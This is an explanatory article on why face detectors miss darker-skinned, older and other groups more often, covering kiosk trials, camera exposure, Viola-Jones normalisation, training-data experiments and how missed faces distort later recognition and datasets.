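System B's 44 failures are enough to show that skin lightness matters, but too few to estimate its effect precisely. In the model, the odds of failure are about 20 times as high for the darkest volunteer as for the lightest. Given the standard error, that multiplier could be as low as 4 or as high as 100. Statisticians often recommend at least ten failures per coefficient, and the full model, before selection, had fewer than six for each of its eight coefficients.

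The model also has no interaction terms, which would allow one characteristic to change the effect of another. Cook and colleagues left them out to avoid fitting chance patterns in a small set of failures. The model therefore assumes that glasses multiply the odds by the same amount for everyone, and the prediction of nearly 40% for the darkest-skinned person with glasses depends on that assumption. If head coverings cause more trouble for people with dark skin than for others, this analysis would not show it.

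The model ranks people fairly well by one common measure. Given a randomly chosen person whom System B failed and another whom it did not, the model assigns the first person a higher predicted risk 84% of the time. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated it on the same people they used to fit the model.

The link between System B's failures and its detector is inferred from similar results. System B used Haar cascades, and a Haar cascade run on other pictures of the same people failed at a similar rate, with similar effects of skin lightness, head coverings and glasses. The effect of glasses is the strongest evidence of the three, because dlib's detector also did worse on dark skin and head coverings but showed no clear effect of glasses. However, age affected System B's failures but not the cascade's, and Cook and colleagues accept that the detector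 may not have caused that effect.

A more direct test would have compared the 52 people the cascade missed with the 44 System B failed, but the paper does not report how much the two groups overlap. It also does not report running the cascade on the pictures that System B took and then rejected, which could have shown whether the kiosk had missed the face or rejected the picture for some other reason, such as blur. The detector is still the most likely cause of most of the failures, but how much the camera and the quality check contributed is unknown.

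The neural network had no failures in 622 pictures, but by the rule given earlier, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. For the darkest tenth of the volunteers, around 62 people, the limit is nearly 5%, so the result does not prove that the network works equally well for everyone. The result also applies only to pictures that had passed one kiosk's quality check. In *FairDeFace*, a detector of the same general type found almost nobody in one collection. Still, the network clearly did better than the cascade on the same pictures, and it had been freely available since at least 2018, when the public repository the researchers took it from was last changed.

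### Why a trial with volunteers caught the problem

International standards distinguish three types of biometric test. A technology test runs one component, such as a detector or a matcher, on a fixed collection of images. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing products, and most of the benchmark studies of detection use it. But the images may not resemble those from a particular kiosk, and researchers often can't go back and measure the skin of the people in them. A technology test of the Haar cascade on the enrolment portraits would have produced a failure rate of 0.32%.

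An operational test examines a complete system in service, with its regular users. Such a test might have revealed that System B was turning away about one traveller in 14. But privacy rules usually limit what testers may record about the public, so the testers would have had trouble working out who those travellers were or why the kiosk failed them. Testers also do not control the light, the crowds or how hurried the users are.

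In a scenario test, such as the trial of the two kiosks, testers can measure each person's skin with an instrument, record the whole encounter on video and keep the light constant, so they can look for the cause when something goes wrong. But they need a suitable building and many volunteers. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (IDSL), which staffs the Maryland facility, told state legislators that a statistically meaningful test typically takes hundreds. It also advised buyers to check that the version they receive is the one that was tested, because companies often update their algorithms.

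The laboratory earns its income from such tests and so has an interest in promoting them, but its argument here is sound. Scenario tests are still limited, because a briefed volunteer in a laboratory behaves differently from a tired passenger with luggage, so System B's 7.05% is not a forecast of its failure rate at an airport.

### Earlier trials at the same laboratory

The kiosk result may have surprised the manufacturer more than it surprised the laboratory. Since 2018, DHS has invited companies to enter their systems in trials called Biometric Technology Rallies. In the first, 363 members of the public used unstaffed systems that had to process each person in under 10 seconds on average. Howard, Blanchard and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of High-Throughput Biometric Systems*, found that systems failed to identify people mainly because they had not acquired a usable sample,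 and less because of matching failures. The designers had predicted the matching errors fairly well but had not foreseen the acquisition errors. The government technology news site FedScoop reported that some systems failed to acquire a reading as much as 20% of the time.

Three years later, the 2021 rally tested 50 combinations of camera system and matching algorithm on 601 people. Image acquisition was still the larger problem, accounting for three quarters of the errors, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022).

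These figures cover every kind of acquisition failure. Someone who walks past in five seconds may never face the camera, and no detector can make up for that. The rallies show that systems lose most people before matching begins, but not how many of those people a detector missed.

Vemury and Sirotin state in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (2022) that failures to acquire were more common among volunteers with darker skin, though they give no separate rates. In the rally results they present, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst showed a 10% difference by skin tone. Sirotin said in Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* that when the laboratory tested people in face masks, errors for darker-skinned volunteers arose in both acquisition and matching.

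Testers did identify the detector as the weak part of a prototype for TSA PreCheck, a programme that speeds selected passengers through US airport security, according to a DHS report from January 2025. The matching worked well, but the algorithm that checked whether a photograph contained a face was right only 88% to 97% of the time, and its accuracy varied with skin tone, race, gender and age, according to the passages quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. The agency responded by letting staff take the photograph manually, which adds two or three seconds per passenger. Cook and colleagues do not name their kiosks, so this prototype may or may not be one of the products they tested.

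## Why are some faces harder for detectors to find?

HP offered an early explanation in December 2009, after the video of its webcam spread. Tony Welch, a social media strategist at the company, said that the software relied on "standard algorithms" that measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose (The Register, 2009). He thought the camera might have trouble when too little light fell on the foreground.

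Welch described something very close to the first two features in the Viola-Jones detector. His account is only part of the explanation. It suggests that darker skin leads to fewer detections because it produces less contrast, but the Viola-Jones method includes a step that cancels many differences in contrast. To explain the gaps in detection, we have to look separately at what the camera records, what the detector measures, and which faces it was trained on.

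### How a camera loses facial detail

Most cameras set their exposure automatically from the brightness of the whole scene. If a person stands in front of a window or a white wall, the camera lets in less light and the face comes out dark. This happens to everyone, but darker skin reflects less light, so it starts closer to black. An ordinary digital picture stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and in a very dark face, an eyelid and an eyebrow may be stored as the same number. Detail can also be lost through clipping, when a strong lamp makes a pale forehead and cheek too bright for the scale and the camera records both as 255.

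Even controlled photography produces exposure errors. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) examined official photographs taken under controlled conditions and found that the brightness of facial skin ranged over most of the scale. Photographs of African Americans were more often under-exposed, and those of Caucasians were more often over-exposed. The paper suggests aiming for a skin brightness of 160 to 205, about a quarter of the observed range. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that photographs of African Americans met the international standard for passport pictures less often, and speculated that photographers generally do not adjust the lighting to the sitter's skin tone. Both studies concern recognition, but detectors receive the same pictures.

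Dim light also adds noise. Light reaches the sensor as separate photons, and a pixel that receives $N$ of them on average will vary by about $\sqrt N$ from one picture to the next. Suppose each pixel on the cheeks receives 900 photons and each pixel around the eyes 450. The difference between two such pixels, compared with its noise, is

$$\frac{900-450}{\sqrt{900+450}}\approx 12$$

With a third of the light, the counts are 300 and 150, and the ratio falls to about 7. Brightening the picture afterwards does not help, because it multiplies the noise along with the face. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* warns that raising the contrast of a badly exposed picture produces random textures that software could mistake for facial features.

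How much a person's skin affects the result depends on the camera. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* describes an earlier study in which recognition failed more often for African Americans than for White people. Poor pictures of people with less reflective skin explained the difference better than race did, and the effect varied by camera.

An overall score for picture quality may hide differences between skin tones. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested the reference software for a draft international standard on three collections of photographs. The overall score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones, but two of the software's component measures, average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light), gave lower scores to darker skin. Even a well-exposed picture of dark skin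 is darker than one of light skin, so a kiosk that rejects faces for low brightness could turn away people whose pictures are usable.

Camera position matters too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its tests of face recognition, notes that a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph them at an angle, which makes recognition fail more often. The size of that angle depends heavily on distance. If a camera is 1.6 metres above the floor and a tall person's eyes are at 1.85 metres, the camera looks up at them by

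$$\arctan\frac{0.25}{0.60}\approx 23^\circ$$

when they stand 60 centimetres away, but by only 7° from two metres. NIST expects little variation of this kind in police mugshots, for which the camera is about two metres away. This geometry could explain why dlib's detector missed more tall people in the kiosk trial, although nobody has tested the explanation by moving the camera.

### One feature, worked through

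The first feature in the Viola-Jones detector compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks. Suppose the eye band has an average brightness of 60 and the cheek band 120, a difference of 60. In a picture a third as bright, the bands measure 20 and 40, a difference of only 20. If the detector required a difference of 30, it would accept the first face and reject the second.

Viola and Jones anticipated this. Their program adjusts each feature for the standard deviation of brightness in the window, which measures how widely the pixels vary:

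$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum x^2-m^2}$$

Here $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, $N$ the number of pixels and $m$ their average brightness. (The paper prints the two terms under the root in the wrong order.) If half the window has a brightness of 60 and the other half 120, the standard deviation is 30, and the adjusted difference is 60 / 30 = 2. In the darker picture, the standard deviation is 10 and the adjusted difference is 20 / 10 = 2. The adjusted difference is the same in both pictures, so uniform darkening alone cannot explain a missed face.

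The adjustment works less well when the window also contains something bright. The training windows extend beyond the facial features to include the hairline and the outline of the cheeks, so they often include a little background. The last two rows of this table assume that a wall with a brightness of 240 fills a tenth of the window.

| Window | Eyes and cheeks | Difference | Standard deviation | Adjusted difference |
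|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit face | 60 and 120 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Face a third as bright | 20 and 40 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Well-lit face, bright wall | 60 and 120 | 60 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Face a third as bright, same wall | 20 and 40 | 20 | 64 | 0.3 |

Some detectors adjust for lighting by dividing the difference in brightness between parts of a face by the standard deviation of brightness in the detection window. This cancels the effect of dim light only if everything in the window darkens together. When only the face is darker, because of its skin or because the light comes from behind, the adjusted difference shrinks. A wall behind the face raises the standard deviation, which reduces the adjusted difference much more for a dark face than for a well-lit one.

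This fits Viola and Jones's observation that their detector sometimes failed in harsh backlight, with a very dark face against a light background. They found that a different adjustment, which ignores extreme pixels, improved detection in such pictures but was too slow for a real-time detector.

The detector may reject a very dim face before it computes the first feature. Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project*, a copy of OpenCV's code, skips every window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 10 or less. The darker face in the example, without the wall, has a standard deviation of exactly 10. Real windows usually vary more because they contain hair, eyebrows and perhaps a collar, so the rule should matter only in dim, flat pictures. Other versions of the detector use different cut-offs. The one in Wang's (2014) *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* discards windows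 only if their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is below one. Two programs that use "Viola-Jones" can therefore treat the same dim face differently. It is not known whether any of the faces that OpenCV's cascade missed in the kiosk trial fell below its cut-off, but someone with the pictures could check quickly.

Noise affects this first feature less than it affects small features that compare only a few pixels, because each band averages many pixels and the random errors mostly cancel. The adjustment can't help the small features, since it amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

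Viola and Jones report that their detector usually fails when the eyes are hidden but usually succeeds when only the mouth is covered. This is because the first stage of the cascade uses only two features, and both depend on the eyes. Glasses raised the cascade's failure rate in the kiosk trial, possibly because frames and reflections change the brightness around the eyes.

Newer detectors based on neural networks commonly rescale every picture by the same fixed numbers, so a dark picture stays dark and the network has to learn to cope with it from its training examples. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested DETR, a neural network that detects whole people, on artificially darkened photographs from FACET. The network did worse on every skin tone as the pictures got darker, and it detected people with lighter skin with higher confidence. That advantage for lighter skin can't be a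 general rule about neural networks, because the person detectors in the Sony test did better on the darkest skin.

### Does unbalanced training data cause the gap?

A detector's cut-offs come from the faces in its training data. If nearly all of those faces have an adjusted eye-to-cheek difference above 1, the learning algorithm can set a cut-off that rejects a face at 0.3 and still accept nearly all the training faces. Viola and Jones trained their detector on 4,916 faces from a random crawl of the web but gave no breakdown by race, sex or age. People often assume that such collections contain too few dark-skinned faces and that this causes the gap.

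Moussi and colleagues tested part of that assumption by leaving one group at a time out of the training data. They first removed every WIDER FACE image that contained a badly blurred, heavily hidden or very small face, reasoning that if one group's pictures were blurrier, its recall would fall for a reason unrelated to ethnicity. Their annotator then labelled the remaining faces as Asian, Black, Indian or White, and as male or female.

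The paper reports that the resulting dataset has 16,256 images, but this is probably the number of faces. The counts for the eight combinations of ethnicity and sex add up to exactly 16,256, and WIDER FACE has public boxes for only about 16,100 images, even before any are removed. About 71% of the total is White, and each of the other three ethnic groups makes up roughly a tenth.

The team trained the YOLOv5 detector three times on each version of the data and averaged the results. Every reduced version had the same number of images. The team used the same test images throughout, chosen to be about equally difficult for each group.

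When the training data included all four groups, recall was lowest for Black faces, and the disparity was 0.024. Recall was slightly lower for White faces than for Asian and Indian faces. The table shows the results of leaving one group out of the training data.

| Group left out | Recall, Asian | Recall, Black | Recall, Indian | Recall, White | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.025 |
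| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.021 |

The second row supports the idea that training data matters. When the detector was trained without Black faces, its recall for them was 0.835, two to three percentage points lower than in the other two versions, and the disparity rose to 0.033.

Most of the other results are evidence against the idea that a group's share of the training data determines how well the detector finds its faces. White faces were seven times as common as Asian or Indian ones, but the detector's recall was lower for them. Black faces were about as common as Asian and Indian ones, yet even when they were included in training, recall for them was five or six points below that for the best group. The detector also found Asian faces just as well when it was trained on none.

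A detector may need examples of a group only if that group's faces differ from the rest in ways that affect detection, which would reconcile these results. A detector trained on White and Indian faces may need little extra training to find Asian faces, while many Black faces may be darker in the picture than any others in the training data. This is a guess, and the experiment did not measure brightness. Moussi and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from how the model learns, because they had made the test equally difficult for each group. But they matched the groups using labels for properties such as blur and hidden faces, which may not capture how well the camera exposed each face.

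The experiment also doesn't show whether balancing the training data would help. The team trained detectors without a given group, but did not try increasing the share of Black faces. It never left out White faces either, so we don't know how much the detector depends on the majority.

The differences are small enough for chance to matter. If the test set contained 330 Black faces, about a fifth of the total, a fall of two or three points would mean seven to ten more missed faces. All the detectors were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more reliable, but the paper's table doesn't show how much the results varied across the three training runs.

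Moussi and colleagues repeated the experiment for sex, leaving either men or women out of the training data. With both included, recall was 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men. When men were left out, recall for men fell to 0.711 and recall for women rose to 0.788. Leaving out women halved the disparity, from 0.015 to 0.007, but only because recall for women fell to 0.745 while recall for men hardly changed.

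These figures are not comparable with the ones for ethnicity. Recall is above 0.83 for every ethnic group but below 0.79 for both sexes. Overall recall is a weighted average of the groups' recalls, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The two sets of results therefore can't come from running the same detector on the same faces at the same IoU thresholds, and the paper does not explain the difference. Comparisons within each experiment are still useful.

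### When a gap disappears after adjustment

Groups in a collection of photographs often differ in more than demographics. One group may appear more often in crowd scenes, where faces are small, or in sports pictures, where faces are turned away. Researchers call such a difference a confounder if it also affects whether the detector finds a face.

In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction*, Parte, Valle and colleagues (2026) used statistical controls to separate the effects of age, gender and race from those of visual factors in the image. They studied software that locates landmarks on a face after a detector has found it, so their evidence about detection is indirect. Head pose and face resolution affected accuracy far more than any demographic characteristic did. When they controlled for these visual factors, the differences by gender and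 race vanished, but the software still located landmarks less accurately on older people.

It would be easy to conclude that the gender and race gaps were never real. An invented example from detection shows why this is too quick. Suppose a detector finds 95% of large faces and 70% of small ones, regardless of group. In group A, 80% of the faces are large, and in group B only 40% are. The recalls are

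$$\text{A: } 0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.70=0.90\qquad\text{B: } 0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.70=0.80$$

The 10-point gap disappears when we compare faces of the same size. Differences in face size therefore explain the gap, but the detector still misses people in group B twice as often overall.

Whether the gap is still a fairness problem depends on why group B's faces are small. If the test collection happens to include more crowd scenes for group B, the gap comes from the test and may not appear elsewhere. If a kiosk's fixed camera photographs short people from too far above, the bad angle is part of the service they receive. An engineer would learn from the adjusted figures that the camera needs attention and the detector may not. A regulator who wants to know whether people get equal service needs the unadjusted figures from the place where the system is used.

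Controls can also hide the effect a study is meant to measure. Skin tone affects a detector largely through the brightness and contrast of the face in the picture. A researcher who controls for brightness may therefore find no effect of skin tone, even if the detector misses dark-skinned people far more often because their faces come out too dark. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem in the kiosk trial by measuring skin tone with an instrument instead of from the kiosk's picture. That measurement predicted failures better than race did.

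Age was the only characteristic that still mattered after Parte and colleagues made their adjustments, which agrees with the benchmark tests of detection. The cause is still unclear, because other things besides pose and resolution change with age. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019) compared older adults with and without dementia and found that landmarks were less accurate for those with dementia, especially around the mouth, eyes and nose. Since both groups were older adults, old age alone cannot explain the difference. Retraining the software on other collections made it much more accurate for both groups, but the gap remained.

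## How does a detection error affect the stages that follow?

A detection error can affect later stages in four ways. If the detector misses a face, the later stages produce no result for that person. If it draws an inaccurate box, they work from a badly cropped image. If it reports a face where there is none, they may analyse a tattoo or a patch of wall as a face. And when developers use a detector to collect photographs, the faces it misses are absent from the data they use to train and test other models.

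Researchers often write that bias in detection passes to later stages. This follows directly for missed faces, because if a detector misses a larger share of one group's faces, a smaller share reaches the later stages. A few studies have measured how many faces are missed in each group. The evidence about the effects of inaccurate bounding boxes and false detections is mostly indirect. The claim that missed faces distort later models is largely an assumption, although researchers have measured parts of the process.

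### Missed faces

For a person to get the right result, the detector must find the face and the later stage must then analyse it correctly. For group $g$,

$$P(\text{success}\mid g)=P(\text{found}\mid g)\times P(\text{correct}\mid \text{found}, g)$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes only that a face must be detected before the later stage can succeed on it. The two stages don't have to fail independently.

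Take the miss rates that Cook and colleagues' model predicts for OpenCV's Haar cascade on kiosk pictures: 24.34% for the darkest skin in their trial and 0.28% for the lightest. Suppose that a recognition stage is then right for 99% of the faces it receives from either group. The system succeeds for

$$0.7566\times0.99=74.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9972\times0.99=98.7\%$$

of people. An auditor who tests recognition only on found faces measures 99% for both groups and reports no gap, while the complete system fails one person in four at one end of the range and about one in 80 at the other.

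The detector also limits what later stages can achieve, so even perfect recognition could not raise the first figure above 75.7%. Without changing the detector, a developer could equalise the groups only by making recognition fail for about 24% of the light-skinned people it received, which would not improve results for the other group.

Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, measured how often a commercial product missed faces. They were working on software that recognises pain from facial expressions, which could help people with severe dementia who cannot say that they are in pain. They generated 10,710 portraits of 5,355 invented people, each shown once with a neutral face and once either in pain or with another expression, such as laughter. They ran every portrait through FaceReader, a program that measures facial muscle movements. The table gives the percentage of portraits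 in which FaceReader found no face.

| Group | All pictures | Pain | Other expression | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4 | 29.9 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| South Asian | 6.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| White | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FaceReader also missed older faces more often than young ones (6.8% against 1.2%) and men more often than women (6.6% against 2.0%). It missed Black men most often, at 18.8%, compared with 4.8% for Black women.

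The pictures should have been easy to process, because nearly all the faces looked straight at the camera and the team had instructed the image generator to leave out hats and glasses. Automatic quality scores were the same for Black and White faces, and another program, Py-Feat, estimated the head pose in every picture. The fault therefore seems to lie with FaceReader. The size of the gap may still differ for real patients, because the generator may have drawn pain more dramatically for some groups than for others.

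FaceReader failed most often on faces in pain, which are the ones a pain monitor exists to find. Suppose half of the pictures of each group show pain and half are neutral, and a later stage recognises pain perfectly in every face it receives. At the failure rates in the table, it would report pain in

$$\frac{0.701}{0.701+0.963}=42\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.964}{0.964+1.000}=49\%$$

of the Black and White faces that FaceReader found, though the true figure is 50% for both. If a care home treated "no face found" as "no pain", the figures would be 35% and 48%.

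Taati and colleagues calculated pain scores for the 95.8% of pictures that FaceReader could process. That was enough for their purpose of checking that the generated expressions looked like pain. Comparing pain scores between groups would need more care, because the missing pictures are not a random sample.

They also tested a separate pain model that did not use FaceReader's output. It gave a randomly chosen face in pain a higher score than a randomly chosen face without pain 69.7% of the time for Black faces and 69.0% for White ones. An audit of this model alone would find almost no difference between Black and White faces. But like FaceReader, the model did worse on older faces than on young ones (66.3% compared with 72.9%), and worse on men than on women. A product that combined the two programs would probably miss older faces more often and assess pain less accurately in those it detected,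 even though older people are its intended users.

### How recognition tests count missing faces

People who test recognition have to decide what to do about failures to enrol, which often happen because the algorithm found no face. They can leave these failures out of the accuracy figures and report them separately, or they can count each one as a failed match. If $f_g$ is a group's failure-to-enrol rate and $m_g$ is the share of genuine matches that the algorithm rejects among the remaining pictures, the two methods give

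$$m_g\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_g+(1-f_g)\,m_g$$

The adjustment instead lowers the rate of false matches, in which the algorithm takes two different people for the same person. A rate of $a_g$ among usable pictures becomes $(1-f_g)\,a_g$ among all pictures, because the algorithm cannot falsely match a face it did not find. An invented example shows the effect when detection can fail in only one of the two photographs in each comparison.

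| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to enrol | 1% | 10% |
| Genuine matches rejected, failures left out | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Genuine matches rejected, failures counted | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| False matches, failures left out | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| False matches, failures counted | 0.099% | 0.090% |

When detection failures are counted, the system turns away group B four times as often. Group B is also slightly less likely to be falsely matched, which does little to help a traveller at a gate but might matter more to someone the police are searching for with the same software.

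NIST (2019) gives failure-to-enrol rates in separate tables in its running report on one-to-one comparison, which it was still updating in March 2026 (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). The March 2025 version of its separate demographic tables lists each algorithm's best and worst group error rates and several ratios between them, but has no column for failures to enrol. Readers therefore cannot tell from these tables how much missing faces contribute to a group's error rate.

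That omission probably matters little for false matches, which NIST measures on high-quality frontal portraits. It could matter more for wrongly rejected matches, which NIST measures by comparing those portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration lanes, because a detector is more likely to fail on the lane photographs.

Companies also have a stake in how testers count these pictures. At a NIST conference in 2025, ROC, which sells face recognition software, asked what to do about poor-quality pictures that all the leading algorithms fail on. It suggested that NIST could remove them from its benchmarks or credit vendors for flagging them. Flagging is useful when somebody can take another photograph. But crediting vendors for refusing pictures would also reward software that refuses one group's pictures more often, unless the tester publishes refusals by group.

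The choice of detector and its settings can affect how many pictures a face recognition test loses. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight recognition systems on synthetic faces that he placed in passport photographs, everyday scenes and simulated security footage. A detector called SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the pictures. When he added a second detector, YuNet, for those pictures, the failure rate fell to 3.4%. A commercial product that he calls System C failed on 22% with its default minimum distance between the eyes of 0.10, and on 3.3% when he lowered the minimum to 0.015.

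Most of the pictures that System C rejected at its default setting were small faces from security footage. Recognition differed little between groups on passport photographs, but on security footage South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had almost none. An evaluator who kept the default setting would therefore have unknowingly excluded much of the evidence of bias.

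Suppose 90% of group A's faces are clear and 10% are difficult, while 70% of group B's are clear and 30% are difficult. In both groups, the recognition stage is right for 99% of clear faces and 60% of difficult ones. One detector finds every face, and another finds only the clear ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every face: right among found faces | 95.1% | 87.3% | 7.8 |
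| Finds clear faces only: right among found faces | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Finds clear faces only: right among all faces | 89.1% | 69.3% | 19.8 |

The worse detector makes the recognition stage look perfectly fair while more than doubling the gap in the service people receive. Geradts therefore recommends that every validation report state the detector's settings and the failure-to-enrol rate for each group. He adds that in casework, human examiners often have to compare the rejected pictures without the software's help.

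### Poor boxes

A poor box does its damage through alignment, because the software looks for landmarks inside the box. Suppose the eyes are 60 pixels apart and the software places one of them 6 pixels too low. It will rotate the whole face by

$$\arctan\frac{6}{60}\approx5.7^\circ$$

before passing it on. If it places the eye 6 pixels too far out, it will think the eyes are 66 pixels apart and shrink the face by 9%. The recognition stage then compares features that no longer line up with those in the reference photograph. With eyes 200 pixels apart, the same 6-pixel mistake would rotate the face by only 1.7°, so small faces are more vulnerable.

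Alignment can also correct for a poor box. If the landmark software finds the eyes and mouth despite a loose box, the aligned face comes out the same as with a tight one. A box that fails a strict IoU requirement may therefore do no harm, so we can't infer the size of the gap at the next stage from a gap in average recall over ten IoU requirements. Poor boxes are more likely to harm older people, whose landmarks the software located less accurately in Parte and colleagues' tests, even with pose and resolution accounted for.

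A researcher could directly measure how errors in the detector's boxes affect a later stage by keeping that stage fixed, moving or resizing the boxes by known amounts, and recording accuracy for each group. Swapping one detector for another would be more realistic, but it also changes which faces the later stage receives, so the researcher would have to compare only the faces that both detectors found.

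There is indirect evidence that bad crops hurt recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) tested searches with photographs from kiosks that resembled cash machines and were not designed for face recognition. Even the more accurate algorithms often failed in over 20% of searches, which the report attributes to faces cut off at the edge of the picture and heads tilted far down. The camera had cut off those faces, so the figure does not measure how often a detector's box does the same.

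A detection box can also include too much. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for whole people on a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, then labelled the gender and ethnicity of the people it found. Some boxes contained both a man and a woman, and others showed too little of a person to judge, so the team trained its gender classifier to answer "mixed" or "unclear" as well as "male" or "female". A classifier without those options has to label every box male or female, and mistakes caused by a bad box will look like classification errors.

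### False detections

The team also had someone check the detector's boxes in 200 images. The detector had drawn a box around something that was not a person in 10% of the images and had missed somebody in 7.5%. With 200 images, the margin of error on the first figure is about 4 points, and detectors for whole people make different mistakes from face detectors. But the check shows that false detections can be as common as misses when developers set a low confidence threshold to find more people, as they did here.

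False detections distort the counts of small groups most. In a collection of 1,000 faces, 20 of which belong to a rare group, ten false detections would increase the total by only 1%. But if a classifier assigned all ten to the rare group, that group's count would rise by 50%.

Unwanted faces can also affect a recognition test. In 2020, NIST removed some pictures from its test of searches through police photographs. Grother and colleagues explain that most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell after the removal. Algorithms also did better when the gallery held only each person's most recent photograph than when it held all of each person's photographs, which reversed the earlier result.

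Detecting a face printed on a T-shirt is technically correct, but it causes the same kind of trouble as a false detection because the system files a stranger's face under the wearer's name. The wearer then becomes hard to find, and anyone who resembles the printed face could be returned as a match. These effects are easy to infer but hard to document by demographic group, because a tattoo detected as a face doesn't belong to any group.

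### Missing faces in later data

Yang and colleagues warn that a biased detector can bias the training data for later classifiers. They give this as a reason to study detectors, and their own experiments deal with detection. For the bias to reach a later classifier, the detector must change the make-up of the training data, and that change must alter how the classifier treats different groups.

The change in make-up is easy to calculate. If group $g$ supplies a share $s_g$ of the faces in the original photographs and the detector finds a share $r_g$ of them, its share of the finished collection is

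$$s'_g=\frac{s_g\,r_g}{\sum_k s_k\,r_k}$$

If the Haar cascade missed faces at the rates predicted from the kiosk trial, a group with the darkest skin that made up 10% of the faces would make up 7.8% of the collection. That loss in numbers is modest, but the loss in variety may be worse, because the missing faces are the badly lit or unusual ones that would have been most useful for training a later model.

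A recent audit shows how such selection enters research. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image generators for portraits of people with various emotions, then used software to estimate the gender, race and age of each face. If the dlib-based detector found no face, they discarded the picture and generated another, until they had 1,000 for each combination of generator and emotion, 56,000 in all. The detector rejected most pictures when the prompt was for a fearful person, because several generators drew people with their hands over their faces. It also removed cartoons and other pictures that did not look like photographs.

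The results therefore describe only the faces that the detector could find, but this probably makes little difference to the main findings. Young Black women, for instance, made up 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of the share that the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator. To produce that shortfall by itself, a detector that found everyone else would have had to miss about three quarters of the young Black women, which is unlikely on frontal portraits.

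Detection errors make smaller results less certain. Wei and colleagues report that prompts for negative emotions, such as fear and sadness, produced more White and more male faces. If the detector tended to miss Black faces with strong expressions, as FaceReader did, it could account for part of the shift towards White faces. If it tended to miss men, the true shift towards male faces would be larger than the shift measured in the audit. The team also generated test pictures from prompts stating each person's gender, race and age. These pictures are well suited to checking a detector, because the person's group is known from the prompt even when the detector finds no face.

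Girrbach and colleagues found strong evidence that the make-up of training data affects the resulting model. They counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular words in the captions of LAION-400M, and a straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. But they did not test what happens when a detector selects the data, because they ran their detector only after others had built the collection, and they had checked that it worked about equally well for different groups. Changing the training data also does not always change the model much. When Moussi and colleagues left all Asian faces out of their detector's training data, this hardly affected how well it found Asian faces.

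Developers train models on faces that a detector has selected. Girrbach and colleagues mention an earlier project that detected 50 million faces in the same collection, mainly to train software that turns faces into numerical descriptions. A direct test would be to train such a model twice, once on the faces a detector finds and once on every face that people have marked in the same photographs, and compare the two models' results for each group.

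### Can fair stages make an unfair system?

Theorists have studied the general problem without reference to faces. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, consider decisions that people must pass one after another, such as getting an interview and then a job. They compare how often qualified people from two groups get through, and prove that under certain assumptions the ratios at the separate stages multiply:

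$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid B)}{P(\text{success}\mid A)}=\frac{P(\text{found}\mid B)}{P(\text{found}\mid A)}\times\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{found},B)}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{found},A)}$$

This is the identity for missed faces, written as a ratio. If both ratios on the right equal 1, the system treats the groups equally, so fair stages sometimes guarantee a fair system. However, small gaps at each stage can add up to a large one. If group A passes detection, landmark location and recognition every time, and group B passes each with a probability of 95%, group B's overall success rate is 85.7%. Each stage would satisfy a rule that allowed gaps of 5 points, but the system would have a gap of about 14 points.

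Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. Suppose the detector finds 98% of faces in group A and 90% in group B, while the later stage is right for 90% of the faces it receives from group A and 98% of those from group B. Both groups then have an overall success rate of 88.2%. If the developer improves the detector so that it finds 98% of both groups, group B's success rate rises to 96.0% while group A's stays at 88.2%. Bower and colleagues give a similar example in which a company triples a minority's chance of an interview, then cuts its chance of being hired after the interview to a third, so the minority's share of jobs equals its share of applications.

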